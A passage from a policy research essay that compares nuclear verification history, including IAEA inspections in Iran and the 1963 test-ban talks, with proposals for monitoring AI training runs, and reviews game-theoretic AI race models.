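| February 2021 to June 2025 | Declared nuclear sites, without the workshops or the wider access | 60% | How many centrifuges Iran had made |
| June 2025 to February 2026 | Undamaged sites | Unknown | Where the enriched uranium was |
| Since 28 February 2026 | The Bushehr power station | Unknown | The status of every other declared site |

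The first two rows separate the effect of monitoring from that of everything else. In the first period, the IAEA repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the main nuclear limits. In May 2018, President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal and restored sanctions. Monitoring stayed the same, but about a year later Iran began to exceed the limits one after another. Intensive monitoring was not enough to keep Iran compliant once the rewards for compliance were gone.

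Iran announced its breaches and inspectors confirmed them, so governments could argue about how to respond without first arguing about the facts. This is the best evidence from Iran for fuller monitoring, and it covers about five years.

Even then, some questions took months to pursue. In early 2020, Iran refused access to two undeclared sites where the IAEA suspected past nuclear work. Crisis Group recorded that Iran gave way in August and that inspectors took samples at the first site soon afterwards. The samples contained traces of uranium that Iran could not credibly explain, so the inspection led to more questions.

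### Losing count

In February 2021, Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol and ended the deal's extra monitoring. Its parliament had demanded this unless sanctions were lifted, so Iran, like North Korea, used inspectors' access to bargain. Inspectors continued to visit the declared enrichment plants. When Iran began to enrich to 20% in advanced centrifuges at Fordow, it agreed to more frequent checks there, according to Crisis Group.

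Monitoring therefore intensified at one declared plant while its overall coverage shrank. Albright, Burkhard and Stricker (2021) concluded in *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* that inspectors had become less able to detect a transfer of equipment or material to undeclared sites. The most serious gap was in the centrifuge workshops. Inspectors could count the centrifuges at Natanz and Fordow, but they no longer knew how many others Iran had made.

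This mattered more as Iran enriched uranium to higher levels. Enriching uranium to 60% takes about 99% of the work needed to reach 90%, the usual level for weapons. By a rough calculation, one group of 166 advanced centrifuges, the size of the one at Fordow, could take a bomb's worth from 60% to 90% in about a month. A small hidden plant could therefore have been enough for Iran in 2025, though it would have been useless to a country with only low-enriched uranium.

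Iran also stopped applying modified Code 3.1, which requires a state to report a new nuclear facility as soon as it decides to build one. The older rule lets a state wait until about 180 days before nuclear material arrives. In June 2025, Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to see it on 13 June, but the war began that day. They have never visited the plant and still do not know exactly where it is.

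### Two reports and two wars

On 12 June 2025, the IAEA's board found that Iran had not complied with its safeguards agreement because it had failed since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared material and activities at several undeclared places. The board added that the agency could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material. Neither statement meant that inspectors had found Iran making a bomb.

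Israel attacked the next day. The United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June, and the fighting ended two days later. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) lists seven declared facilities that contained nuclear material and were damaged in the attacks, including the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow. The agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and Iran passed a law suspending cooperation.

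In September 2025, Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on procedures for inspectors to return. Later that month, the Security Council's earlier sanctions came back into force, and Iran said it would suspend cooperation (Davenport 2025, *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*). Iran formally ended the Cairo agreement on 20 November, the day the IAEA board passed another resolution demanding information. Inspectors still visited undamaged sites, but none of the bombed ones.

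Satellite imagery partly replaced inspections. In February 2026, the IAEA told Iran that it had seen regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20% and 60%. The agency also saw activity at Natanz and Fordow but could not confirm its purpose without access, according to WDEF's *UN nuclear watchdog says it’s unable to verify*. The vehicles at Isfahan could have been removing uranium or clearing rubble. The agency asked for access, and Iran replied that the site had been the target of an illegal attack.

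Bloomberg Government's *Iran Seen Carrying Out Activity at Bombed Nuclear Sites* (2026) reported on 27 February that the unexplained activity might complicate talks between the United States and Iran. The next day, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei.

Both wars therefore began within a day of a finding or report in which the IAEA stressed what its inspectors could not verify. Armies need months to prepare operations of this size, so a report published the day before cannot have led to the decision to attack. It may have affected the timing or made the attack easier to justify.

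### Why inspectors have not returned

A ceasefire in April 2026 led to a memorandum between the United States and Iran in June, but the truce broke down about two weeks after its announcement. *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (Davenport, 2026) describes how the parties disagreed even about whether inspections would resume. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, said they would, but Iran's deputy foreign minister said there was no plan for access to the attacked sites and that a final agreement would settle the matter.

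No final agreement has followed. In early December 2026, talks were stalled, the two countries were still exchanging strikes, and the United States was blockading Iranian ports, according to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026). Since the second war began, inspectors have visited only Bushehr, once in June and once in September. Its reactor runs on Russian uranium enriched to 4.5%, so it is one of the places where inspectors can learn least about a possible bomb.

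Reza Najafi, Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, gave his country's reasons to the board in the *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement* (2026). He argued that access to the bombed sites was impossible during a war and would endanger Iranians and inspectors, and he noted that the IAEA had itself stopped work and withdrawn for safety. He also cited treaty law that lets a state suspend an obligation when unforeseen events make it impossible to perform or radically change the circumstances. In his account, Iran had not chosen to stop, and the attackers were to blame for the lost information.

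Iran has added other conditions. In August, its nuclear chief demanded an approved protocol for inspections in wartime, according to the state broadcaster PressTV's *Iran blocks IAEA inspections of attacked nuclear sites until new protocol established* (2026). PressTV's *Iran’s nuclear chief* (2026) reported that in late November he ruled out inspections of sites under threat or attack while the IAEA refused to condemn the strikes. Iran also fears leaks. After the United States offered up to $20 million for information about the nuclear programme, Iran wrote to the IAEA about the need to keep its work confidential, according to Newsday's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026).

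The United States, Britain, France and Germany reject these arguments. In the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), they acknowledged the earlier safety concerns but cited the IAEA's view that no technical or safety reason now kept inspectors out, and said Iran could not suspend its obligations under any circumstances. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, reported that by November they were accusing Iran of "stonewalling".

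The IAEA agrees with them about the law but has been more conciliatory about how to proceed. It accepts that the attacks created an unprecedented situation. In November it suggested "incremental steps" towards normal inspections, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

The visits to Bushehr, where an attack had damaged a structure about 350 metres from the reactor, cast doubt on Iran's claim that access is impossible. Its fear of further attacks is a more convincing reason for refusing access. If Iran told the IAEA where its uranium was, the United States and Israel might learn the location too, and President Trump has publicly threatened to strike again. Iran would therefore have a reason to refuse even if it had diverted nothing, so its refusal is weaker evidence of cheating than it would be in peacetime.

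In September 2026, the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council by 23 votes to 3, with 8 abstentions, according to the Washington Examiner's *IAEA reports Iran nuclear program to UN Security Council*. China and Russia voted against and can veto any new sanctions, so Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) described the step as largely symbolic. The IAEA had taken its evidence as far as its rules allowed, but its access in Iran did not improve.

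### Whether partial monitoring made things worse in Iran

Iran's first breaches of the deal began in 2019, under full monitoring, so reduced monitoring did not cause them. The American withdrawal explains them better. It probably also explains much of the later reduction in monitoring, since Iran cut access to press for sanctions relief. If one dispute led to both more enrichment and fewer inspections, the fact that they occurred together is weak evidence that one caused the other.

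Enrichment itself is another strong explanation for the strikes. Iran is the only non-nuclear-weapon state in the treaty that has produced uranium enriched to 60%. In June 2025 the IAEA estimated the stock at 440.9 kilograms, of which it had verified 432.9. The stock contained about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, enough for ten bombs by the IAEA's measure. Inspectors had therefore established the most alarming fact about Iran's programme almost to the kilogram, and better monitoring would not have made it less alarming.

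The regional conflict mattered too. Israel had bombed reactors in Iraq and Syria before it attacked Iran, and in 2024 Israel and Iran struck each other directly for the first time. By 2025, Israel had badly weakened Hezbollah, Iran's main ally on Israel's border, and damaged Iran's air defences, which made an attack less dangerous for Israel regardless of what inspectors reported.

Still, partial monitoring probably did some harm compared with the monitoring under the deal. Because inspectors no longer watched the centrifuge workshops after 2021, governments that opposed an attack could not argue that Iran had no hidden plant or that inspectors would see a rush to build a bomb in time. Inspectors would still have seen uranium leaving a declared site, but nobody could be sure where it would go or how quickly Iran could finish enriching it.

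The case that no monitoring would have been better is much weaker. Suppose Iran had expelled every inspector in 2021. Israel and the United States would have relied on their own intelligence, and both might have concluded sooner that Iran was building a bomb. The expulsion would have looked like the start of a race for one. It might have helped Iran hide some targets from bombing, but the main plants were already well known.

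Full access would have settled whether Iran had a secret enrichment plant, but it might also have confirmed old violations. The IAEA and Western governments say that Iran had an organised weapons programme until 2003, so honest answers about the undeclared sites could have brought it more punishment. Saddam Hussein's government had feared the same result from its own admissions in the 1990s.

Since June 2025, cause and effect have largely been reversed, because military action ended monitoring that was still working at the declared plants. Najafi is right to blame the war for the lost knowledge of the stockpile, up to the point when inspectors could have returned. But he blames it for all of the lost knowledge, and the IAEA had lost track of the centrifuges more than four years before the war, when Iran closed the workshops to it.

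### What inspectors could learn if they returned

"Continuity of knowledge" is inspectors' term for an unbroken record of how much nuclear material there is and where it is. With that record, they need to check only what has changed since their last visit. If it breaks, they have to reconstruct it, which in Iran was likely to be long and difficult, according to Al-Monitor's *Verifying Iran's enriched uranium stock long overdue, IAEA report says* (2025). By December 2026 the IAEA had not verified Iran's highly enriched uranium for almost 18 months, though it aims to do so every month.

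Suppose inspectors return and Iran shows them 400 of the 440.9 kilograms of uranium it had enriched to 60% before the strikes. They can weigh it and measure its enrichment precisely. The missing 40.9 kilograms contain about 24.5 kilograms of uranium-235, just under the 25 that the IAEA counts as enough for a bomb. Suppose Iran says the missing cylinders are in a collapsed tunnel. If the tunnel is too dangerous to dig out, inspectors cannot check this. Even finding all 440.9 kilograms would not prove that Iran has no more, because it could have enriched more since the strikes.

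AI chips have an advantage here, because each one can carry a serial number and inspectors could recount them after a gap. But a recount would not show what the chips had computed during the gap. A chip used for six months on a forbidden training run looks like any other used chip, unlike uranium, whose enrichment level changes when it passes through a hidden plant. The trained model may be a set of files stored somewhere else.

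A gap like this can make a later agreement hard to verify. In the June memorandum, published by Iran Watch as *Islamabad Memorandum of Understanding* (2026), Iran promised to maintain the "current status quo" of its nuclear programme until a final deal. But the IAEA did not know the size of the stockpile, whether enrichment had stopped or how many centrifuges Iran had, so it had no baseline for detecting a violation.

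The memorandum also provides that, at a minimum, Iran would dilute its enriched uranium on site under IAEA supervision. Inspectors could verify this well for any uranium Iran brought to them, which would then be much less useful for a bomb. As with North Korea in 1994, the two governments could reduce the danger from the material inspectors can check and put off dealing with the missing material. North Korea's missing plutonium was perhaps enough for one or two bombs, while Iran has enough material for ten, and nobody outside the country has been able to check any of it.

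## The 1963 test ban talks: inspection, assurance and espionage

Iran has a reason not to tell inspectors where its uranium is, since the information might reach the air forces that bombed its plants. Soviet leaders had a similar fear in the early 1960s, when they were negotiating a nuclear test ban with the United States and Britain. They worried that inspectors looking for signs of an explosion might also find targets for American missiles. By 1963 all three governments had accepted some inspections, but they could not agree on how many. The treaty they signed that August left underground tests legal.

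### Three years without inspectors

The three countries had already tried a ban without inspectors when they stopped testing in 1958 while they negotiated. The pause lasted nearly three years, according to CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023). In 1961, President Kennedy asked a panel of scientists whether the Soviet Union could be testing in secret. *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (Jacobson and Stein, 1966) reports that the panel said secret tests were feasible, but it had no evidence of whether they were happening.

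At the end of August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would test again, and exploded the first device on 1 September. Experts thought the series had taken at least six months to prepare. Kennedy had ordered no large-scale preparations, because he expected them to become public and look like a decision to test. The United States did not resume atmospheric tests until April 1962.

The preparations caused no explosion, so better detection instruments would not have given the United States an earlier warning. Inspectors at the test sites might have. That summer the United States had offered to let Soviet or neutral experts examine its sites if it could examine Soviet sites in return, but the Soviet Union rejected the idea as impractical.

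### Earthquakes and explosions

A seismograph records a tremor but may not show whether an earthquake or a bomb caused it. In 1958, scientists from eight countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, estimated how often this would happen. Between 20 and 100 earthquakes a year in continental areas would look the same as a deep explosion of about five kilotons, roughly a third of the Hiroshima bomb, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?*

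More stations would help only if they were in the right places. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, suggested three sites for unmanned stations on Soviet territory. Kennedy (1963), in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, replied that all three lay outside the main earthquake zones. Stations there would detect more tremors but identify few of them as earthquakes. Identifying more of them required stations inside the zones, near Kamchatka and Tashkent. Khrushchev agreed to move two of the three stations.

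A government might also muffle a test by setting it off in a large underground cavity. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) notes that the effect was real, but that how much it mattered in practice depended on uncertain assumptions about the rock, the construction work and the other traces it would leave. Opponents of a ban chose the assumptions that made cheating look easy, while supporters stressed how hard it would be.

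### How the two sides reached three and seven

Dean (1963), in *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25*, explains that the United States originally wanted one inspection for every five unidentified events. Soviet scientists had estimated that there were no more than 60 such events a year in their country, which gave 12 inspections. American scientists expected more events, so the request could rise to 20 inspections. In November 1962 Dean, the chief American negotiator, told a Soviet deputy foreign minister that research had made a figure of eight to ten possible. By early 1963 the United States was asking for seven.

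Khrushchev told Kennedy in June 1961 that more than three inspections a year would amount to espionage. The Soviet Union rejected inspections altogether that November, then in December 1962 offered two or three a year. Khrushchev wrote that he still thought inspections unnecessary and had agreed to them only to make a treaty possible. He believed Dean had said the United States might accept between two and four, which Dean and Kennedy denied. Khrushchev may therefore have thought he was accepting an American offer, only to see the Americans ask for more.

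Dean argued that two or three visits would amount to only one, because the United States could never let itself run out. Dresher's inspection game gives a rough idea of the value of four extra visits. The table shows a violator's expected gain from one secret test if success is worth 1 and getting caught is worth −1.

| Unidentified events in a year | Expected gain with three visits | Expected gain with seven visits |
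|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.48 | 0.04 |
| 20 | 0.72 | 0.37 |
| 60 | 0.90 | 0.77 |

The four extra visits matter a great deal if there are ten unidentified events, but much less if there are 60. With 60 unidentified events and three visits, improving seismology enough to leave only 20 events unidentified would deter slightly more than adding four visits. Both quotas would probably have deterred better than the table implies, because the table treats all events alike, while inspectors would have gone to the most suspicious ones.

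On 28 December 1962 the Soviet ambassador said that the only remaining difference was the number of inspections, according to the US State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, December 28, between Dobrynin and Harriman* (1962). But the two sides also disagreed about what to settle first, according to a joint letter from Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, in the US State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State* (1963). Khrushchev wanted to fix the number and leave the procedures for later, while Kennedy and Macmillan would not fix a number until they knew how inspectors would work.

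The letter suggested a quota covering several years, so inspectors could save visits from a quiet year for a suspicious one. A press report at the time, Papers Past's *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, gave a rumoured total of 30 visits, or slightly more than four a year. The State Department said that nobody had discussed a specific number when its ambassador delivered the plan.

The governments then turned to a ban that needed no inspection visits. In September 1961 Kennedy and Macmillan had proposed ending tests in the atmosphere without international controls. Jacobson and Stein call this almost revolutionary, because the West had never before accepted that its own instruments would be enough. The treaty of August 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but not underground, where the United States tested again the following month.

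### Enough to reassure, but not enough to expose

Kennedy had told Khrushchev that he did not fully understand why inspections caused the Soviet Union such difficulty. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) offers a general explanation. Monitoring that shows whether a state is arming usually also reveals other information, which a rival can use in a war or an arms race.

American officials saw the problem. Coe and Vaynman cite a top secret 1963 paper, written for the US arms control agency, which identified the main Soviet concern as the risk that access to Soviet territory might reveal more targets and help the United States destroy Soviet forces in a strike. A secondary concern, according to the paper, was Soviet leaders' objection to any authority on their territory that they did not control. The Soviet Union did accept on-site inspections in the Antarctic Treaty of 1959,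 where they would not threaten its military secrets.

The fear of targeting was reasonable. In 1955 President Eisenhower had proposed "Open Skies", under which each side's aircraft could photograph the other's territory. *The politics of verification*, from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), examined the plan. The flights could have reassured both sides that no surprise attack was coming. But the United States already had the weapons to attack Soviet nuclear forces. It mainly lacked accurate information about where to aim them, and the flights would have supplied that information.

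In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state may arm in secret and a rival tries to stop it by offering concessions. If the rival's own intelligence is good enough, they can make an agreement with no inspectors. Otherwise the state must open itself to monitoring, and the agreement has to satisfy two conditions:

- **Transparency:** the chance of detecting a violation must be high enough that the state prefers to comply. This is the deterrence threshold.
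- **Security:** the monitoring must not give the rival such an advantage that it would rather attack or build up its own forces than keep the agreement.

An agreement is possible only if t, the chance that monitoring detects a violation, is at least the minimum needed for transparency and at most the maximum that security allows. If the minimum is above the maximum, no level of monitoring works.

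Gan's model of an AI pause also has an upper limit on monitoring, but that limit comes from the cost of monitoring. Coe and Vaynman treat the inspection budget as negligible next to the cost of an arms race. They prove that if monitoring exposed no secrets, some level of monitoring short of perfect would always support an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how the conditions can conflict. The inspected state complies if inspectors would catch at least 40% of violations. The rival gets 3 from keeping the agreement and breaks it if it could get more by using what it has learned.

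| Access | Chance of catching a violation | Rival's payoff from using what it learns, few secrets nearby | The same, many secrets nearby |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites only | 10% | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| A few visits | 25% | 2.2 | 2.7 |
| Regular visits | 45% | 2.5 | 3.4 |
| Visits anywhere | 90% | 3.3 | 4.5 |

Regular visits satisfy both conditions when few secrets lie near the inspected sites, but no level of inspection does when there are many. In that case, a few visits leave the inspected state worse off than none, because they help its rival prepare for a conflict and still don't make a promise of compliance believable.

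A state in the model would never choose that outcome, because without an agreement it does better to keep inspectors out. As in Gan's model, governments could reach it by miscalculating or by compromising between two proposals. A defeated state may also be forced to accept it.

### How well the evidence fits

In Iraq after 1991, the office that hid the country's weapons programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, and the CIA reportedly used inspection visits to coordinate with coup plotters, so the inspections endangered the regime. They also failed to convince Washington that the weapons were gone.

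Coe and Vaynman go further and argue that without this conflict Iraq would have accepted full inspections and there would have been no war in 2003. That is much harder to establish. They point out that the Iraq Survey Group searched the country thoroughly enough at modest cost, but an army had already occupied it by then. The claim also assumes that the United States invaded mainly because of the weapons, which historians dispute.

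The negotiations over intermediate-range missiles in the 1980s are better evidence, because the same two governments failed and then succeeded. The United States first demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its own factories on those terms. It later proposed inspecting only one production site, with a sensor that showed whether a missile leaving the site was a banned type but revealed no technical details of the permitted ones. Both sides signed the treaty in 1987, knowing that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations.

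In that case, monitoring with known gaps satisfied both conditions, and a more thorough system would have failed. The sensor alone does not fully explain the agreement, because the Soviet leadership had also changed its mind about the risk after concluding that its generals were resisting inspection largely to hide incompetence.

The test ban partly fits the theory. The three governments reached agreement where they could rely on their own instruments, but not where they needed site visits. But the theory does not easily explain why the Soviet Union could safely accept three visits a year and not seven. Kennedy had offered to accept any reasonable precautions against spying on the way to a site. He and Macmillan thought the gap "should not be impossible to resolve", and no record shows that five visits would have failed either condition.

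Bargaining tactics and domestic politics may explain the dispute over inspection as much as espionage does. SIPRI concludes that the United States demanded inspection and the Soviet Union resisted it partly to win over public opinion or delay agreement, and that nobody can measure how large a part these motives played.

### The same problem in a data centre

The same data can show whether a country is complying with a treaty and reveal military secrets that the treaty doesn't cover. During a test flight, a missile radios technical readings to the ground. SIPRI's *Technology and politics* explains that these readings reveal how heavy a load the missile can carry, which a 1979 arms treaty limited. They also help a rival estimate the missile's accuracy, which the treaty did not limit. The Soviet Union began to encrypt its readings in the 1970s, and the United States accused it of a violation.

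Daley expects similar trouble with data centres. Daley imagines an agreement requiring the United States and China to declare in advance any training run above a set size. To check that a run stayed under the limit, a monitor might ask how many chips a site has, how they are connected, how busy they are and what they are running. The answers could also reveal how quickly the country can mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do military work. Even summary reports might show the pace of a laboratory's experiments, and knowing about a rival's progress may itself make a race more dangerous.

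Daley argues that the difficulties make each other worse. A government that fears spying restricts what monitors can see. This leaves its rival with doubts, which opponents of the agreement in the rival country use to demand stronger proof. Stronger proof requires more access, which increases the first government's fear of spying. Better analysis can recover some of the missing evidence, but it also extracts more secrets from the same data, including data that the rival stored years earlier. The inspected government has to plan for the worst case and offers less access, so a technically stronger monitor can make agreement harder to reach.

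This is an argument by analogy, and there is no AI agreement to test it on. It also assumes that both governments want early warning of each other's large training runs. If one of them expects a lead in AI to be decisive, it may refuse monitoring even if no secrets are at risk.

The individual steps of Daley's cycle have precedents, but the test ban talks did not follow the whole cycle. As seismology improved, the United States cut the number of inspections it asked for from about 20 to seven. Better seismographs outside the Soviet Union could identify more earthquakes but revealed almost nothing about Soviet missile bases. Better analysis seems most likely to cause the cycle when the data also contain secrets, as detailed logs from a data centre would.

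Daley's main remedy is "filterability". Monitors would learn only whether the inspected government was complying, and that government could check what they had collected, kept and passed on. The missile sensor of the 1980s did something similar at one factory gate. Privacy-preserving technical checks are meant to do the same for computing, but Daley writes that whether they can work against a determined state "remains conjecture". The research the essay cites covers six narrow verification tasks.

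### Whether limited monitoring leads to more

The partial test ban also supports a more hopeful view, in which governments agree on what they can already verify and keep working on the rest. Jacobson and Stein regard the 1963 treaty as the Cold War rivals' first important formal agreement to limit arms. From 1976, the international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing ways to monitor a full ban. Its ideas went into the verification system of the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which covers underground tests. Daley takes the group's work as evidence that countries can test methods together before they agree on a treaty.

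This kind of work avoids most of the dangers of partial monitoring. While the experts were testing their methods, no government had to rely on the results for its security, and a false alarm could not lead to punishment. Scientists could find a system's weaknesses before anyone had a reason to exploit them.

But good verification methods did not produce a treaty by themselves. The full ban came 33 years after the partial one. In the 1980s the geophysicists Lynn Sykes and Jack Evernden argued that on-site inspections were no longer necessary, according to Science for Peace, while President Reagan cited verification problems as his reason for leaving the talks. The order of events also does not show that the partial treaty helped bring about the full one. The partial treaty may have made a full ban seem less urgent, because the underground tests it still allowed release far less radioactive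 fallout.

That benefit has no equivalent in AI. Moving a nuclear test underground removes much of its immediate harm, even though the weapons still improve, but a forbidden training run is just as dangerous at an unmonitored site. To be of much use, an AI agreement that covered only the easily visible data centres would have to make hidden runs slower or more expensive.

AI developers are also unlikely to give governments two decades to prepare. Daley proposes short rounds of testing that could begin as separate national or unofficial exercises involving laboratories, chip makers, cloud companies and independent scientists. The tests would measure what each monitoring system detects, how quickly it gives warning and what else it reveals. The methods used in the most sensitive tests would stay secret so that they didn't help anyone cheat, but the conclusions and their margins of uncertainty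 would be released.

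## Race models: when knowing a rival's progress raises risk

Monitoring whether a rival has kept its promise can reveal not just military secrets but also how advanced the rival's AI programme is.

Proof that a rival is complying makes a government less afraid of being the only one to hold back, but news that the rival's capability is only weeks behind can make it more afraid, even if the rival has broken no rule. Models of technology races are about the effect of news about capability, and in some of them the race is safest when nobody knows who is ahead.

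### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability x, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to µ. It chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions), and its score is x − s. The team with the highest score wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

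The winning team gets 1 if its AI succeeds, and a disaster gives every team 0. If a rival's AI succeeds, a losing team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. µ measures how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. Dropping all precautions adds 1 to a team's score, which can outweigh any difference in capability if µ is 0.5 but rarely does if µ is 10.

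With two teams, the equilibrium safety levels are as follows, up to a maximum of 1:

- **Nobody knows any capability, even their own:** both teams choose µ/(2e).
- **Each team knows only its own capability:** a team with capability x chooses x/(1 + e).
- **Both teams know both capabilities:** the leader chooses D/e, where D is its lead in capability.

When the teams have no information, a team that lowers its safety by a small amount z raises its chance of winning by z/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the gain is z × s × e/µ. But the team would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases it faces an extra risk of z, which lowers its expected payoff by z/2. The gain and the loss are equal when s is µ/(2e).

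When both teams' capabilities are known, the leader has to worry about being overtaken. The second team can win by setting its safety level just below s − D, where s is the leader's safety level, and would get about s − D. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e) × s. The two amounts are equal when s = D/e, so a leader that set its safety level above D/e would give its rival a reason to overtake it.

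### Two teams and three levels of knowledge

Suppose enmity is 1 and µ is 2. The table applies the paper's formulas to three pairs of teams and to the average over all possible pairs.

| Capabilities of the two teams | Chance of disaster, nothing known | Each knows its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 and 1.8 | 0% | 5% | 90% |
| 1.5 and 0.3 | 0% | 25% | 0% |
| 0.4 and 0.3 | 0% | 80% | 90% |
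| Average over all pairs | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Teams that know neither their own capability nor their rival's take full precautions, because skipping them would improve their chances of winning too little to justify the risk. If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams skip precautions and strong ones stay careful, so the winner is dangerous only if both teams are weak. If they also know each other's capability, any close race is dangerous, including one between two strong teams that would otherwise have been careful. But a team with a large lead has less reason to skip precautions.

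Close races are more common than races between two weak teams, especially when µ is large. If µ doubles to 4, the average risk falls to 8% when each team knows only its own capability, but only to 23% when each also knows its rival's.

Welfare also falls, with each team's average payoff dropping from 0.50 when neither team knows any capabilities to 0.33 when each knows only its own and 0.29 when both teams know both capabilities.

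With other numbers, public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge. If enmity and µ are both 0.5, the average risk is 50% when nothing is known, 78% when each team knows only its own capability, and 67% when each team knows both capabilities. For two teams, the formulas imply that public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge when µ is above 1 at an enmity of 1, about 1.44 at 0.9, and about 1.67 at 0.5.

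In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought real AI teams were close to knowing nothing, because nobody knew how hard AI was or which approach would work. Leading laboratories now know much more about what they can build, so the useful comparison for them is between private and public knowledge. Making private knowledge public can raise or lower risk.

### When luck helps decide the winner

In that model, the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let luck play a part. If two states have scores k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability

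exp(m × k₁) / [exp(m × k₁) + exp(m × k₂)]

where m is the decisiveness of the race. A state that leads by 0.1 wins 52% of the time if m is 1, 65% if m is 6 and 88% if m is 20. As m grows without limit, the model turns into the earlier one.

Public knowledge of capabilities leads to more risk than private knowledge when decisiveness and enmity are both high and capability matters enough. When the race is less decisive, public knowledge lowers risk. In an example from Emery-Xu and colleagues with an enmity of 0.9 and a µ of 1.44, the switch comes at a decisiveness of about 6, a threshold specific to that example. As decisiveness approaches zero, the difference disappears because states take full precautions whether knowledge is public or private. States that do not know even their own capability are always at least as safe as states with private knowledge.

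The switch happens because decisiveness matters most to states that know they are close. If a tiny improvement would settle the race, both states have a strong reason to cut corners. If luck matters more, the same improvement gains them little, and both quickly become more careful. States that cannot see how close they are react less to this change in the role of luck.

Public knowledge can also add little risk. With the same enmity and µ, the 2013 formulas give a risk of about 49% in a perfectly decisive race, whether knowledge is private or public. In this example, public knowledge is noticeably worse only at intermediate levels of decisiveness.

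Decisiveness may rise as a technology matures. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942, the United States could forecast fairly accurately how long a bomb would take. If AI follows the same pattern, sharing information about capabilities could calm rivals early and provoke them near the end of the race. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, similarly argues that verification slows an AI race during development but adds instability in the final breakout stage. Tan thinks sharing the winner's prize could offset this.

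### How well history and people fit the models

Emery-Xu and colleagues use the missile race of the 1950s to show how secrecy can raise risk. The Soviet Union exaggerated its progress, and the US Air Force expected it to have hundreds of long-range missiles by 1959. The United States rushed to build its own, then learned in 1961 that it had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's four. The United States still built more than 1,000 by 1965, so accurate information did not end the build-up.

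The space race is their example of public knowledge raising risk. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, and the United States, which had given its own satellite programme low priority, sped it up and launched a satellite four months later. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret and did not set off a race with its rivals. These cases fit the theory, but they differed in many other ways, and the speed or size of a programme only roughly indicates how much safety a state gave up.

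The models also assume that a state will stop competing once it knows it is far behind, but people may do the opposite. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players chose between safe and unsafe development for at least five rounds, after which the game had a 20% chance of ending each round. As the title indicates, falling behind led players to take more risks. If governments react the same way, telling a state how far behind it is could be dangerous even when the gap is large.

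### Races with no promise to break

Neither race model includes a treaty, an inspector or a punishment, so a team can be reckless but cannot violate an agreement. "Public information" in these models means that every team knows how capable the others are. The results are a reason to worry about what monitoring might disclose, but they are not evidence that checking compliance is harmful. They also compare exact knowledge with none, so they provide little evidence about sensors that make mistakes.

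Both papers recognise that agreements could change their results. Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can hinder trust and make agreements harder to reach. Emery-Xu and colleagues write that information plays a different role where agreements are possible, because states can make their own behaviour depend on what others do. By contrast, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) suggests, without modelling it, that a moratorium on superintelligence would be stable in more circumstances if countries were less certain who was ahead.

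If the promise is to limit capability, information about a rival's capability is also evidence of whether it has complied. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can race or keep pace with safety research. Each sees its rival's capability only after a delay, and races too if the rival has raced ahead. A long delay makes cheating more attractive, as a long response window does in an AI pause.

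A calculation from their formulas shows how much a delay in seeing a rival's progress can matter. Suppose racing adds one unit of capability a year while safety research advances by half a unit. Each unit raises a firm's own profits by about 20% and lowers its rival's by about 10%, and firms discount future profits at 30% a year. If getting ahead of safety research brings a 6% annual risk of disaster, restraint can last only if each firm sees the other's capability within about ten and a half months. At a 9% risk, restraint can last even with a delay of about six years. Below 5%, the firms will not hold back however quickly they see each other's progress.

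### Safety warnings that reveal progress

A safety report may reveal a laboratory's progress even if it omits all technical details. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, models a laboratory that finds verifiable evidence of a dangerous capability. A public warning lets others prepare, but it is also evidence to a rival that the laboratory is ahead, because advanced laboratories make such discoveries more often. The rival then decides whether to speed up.

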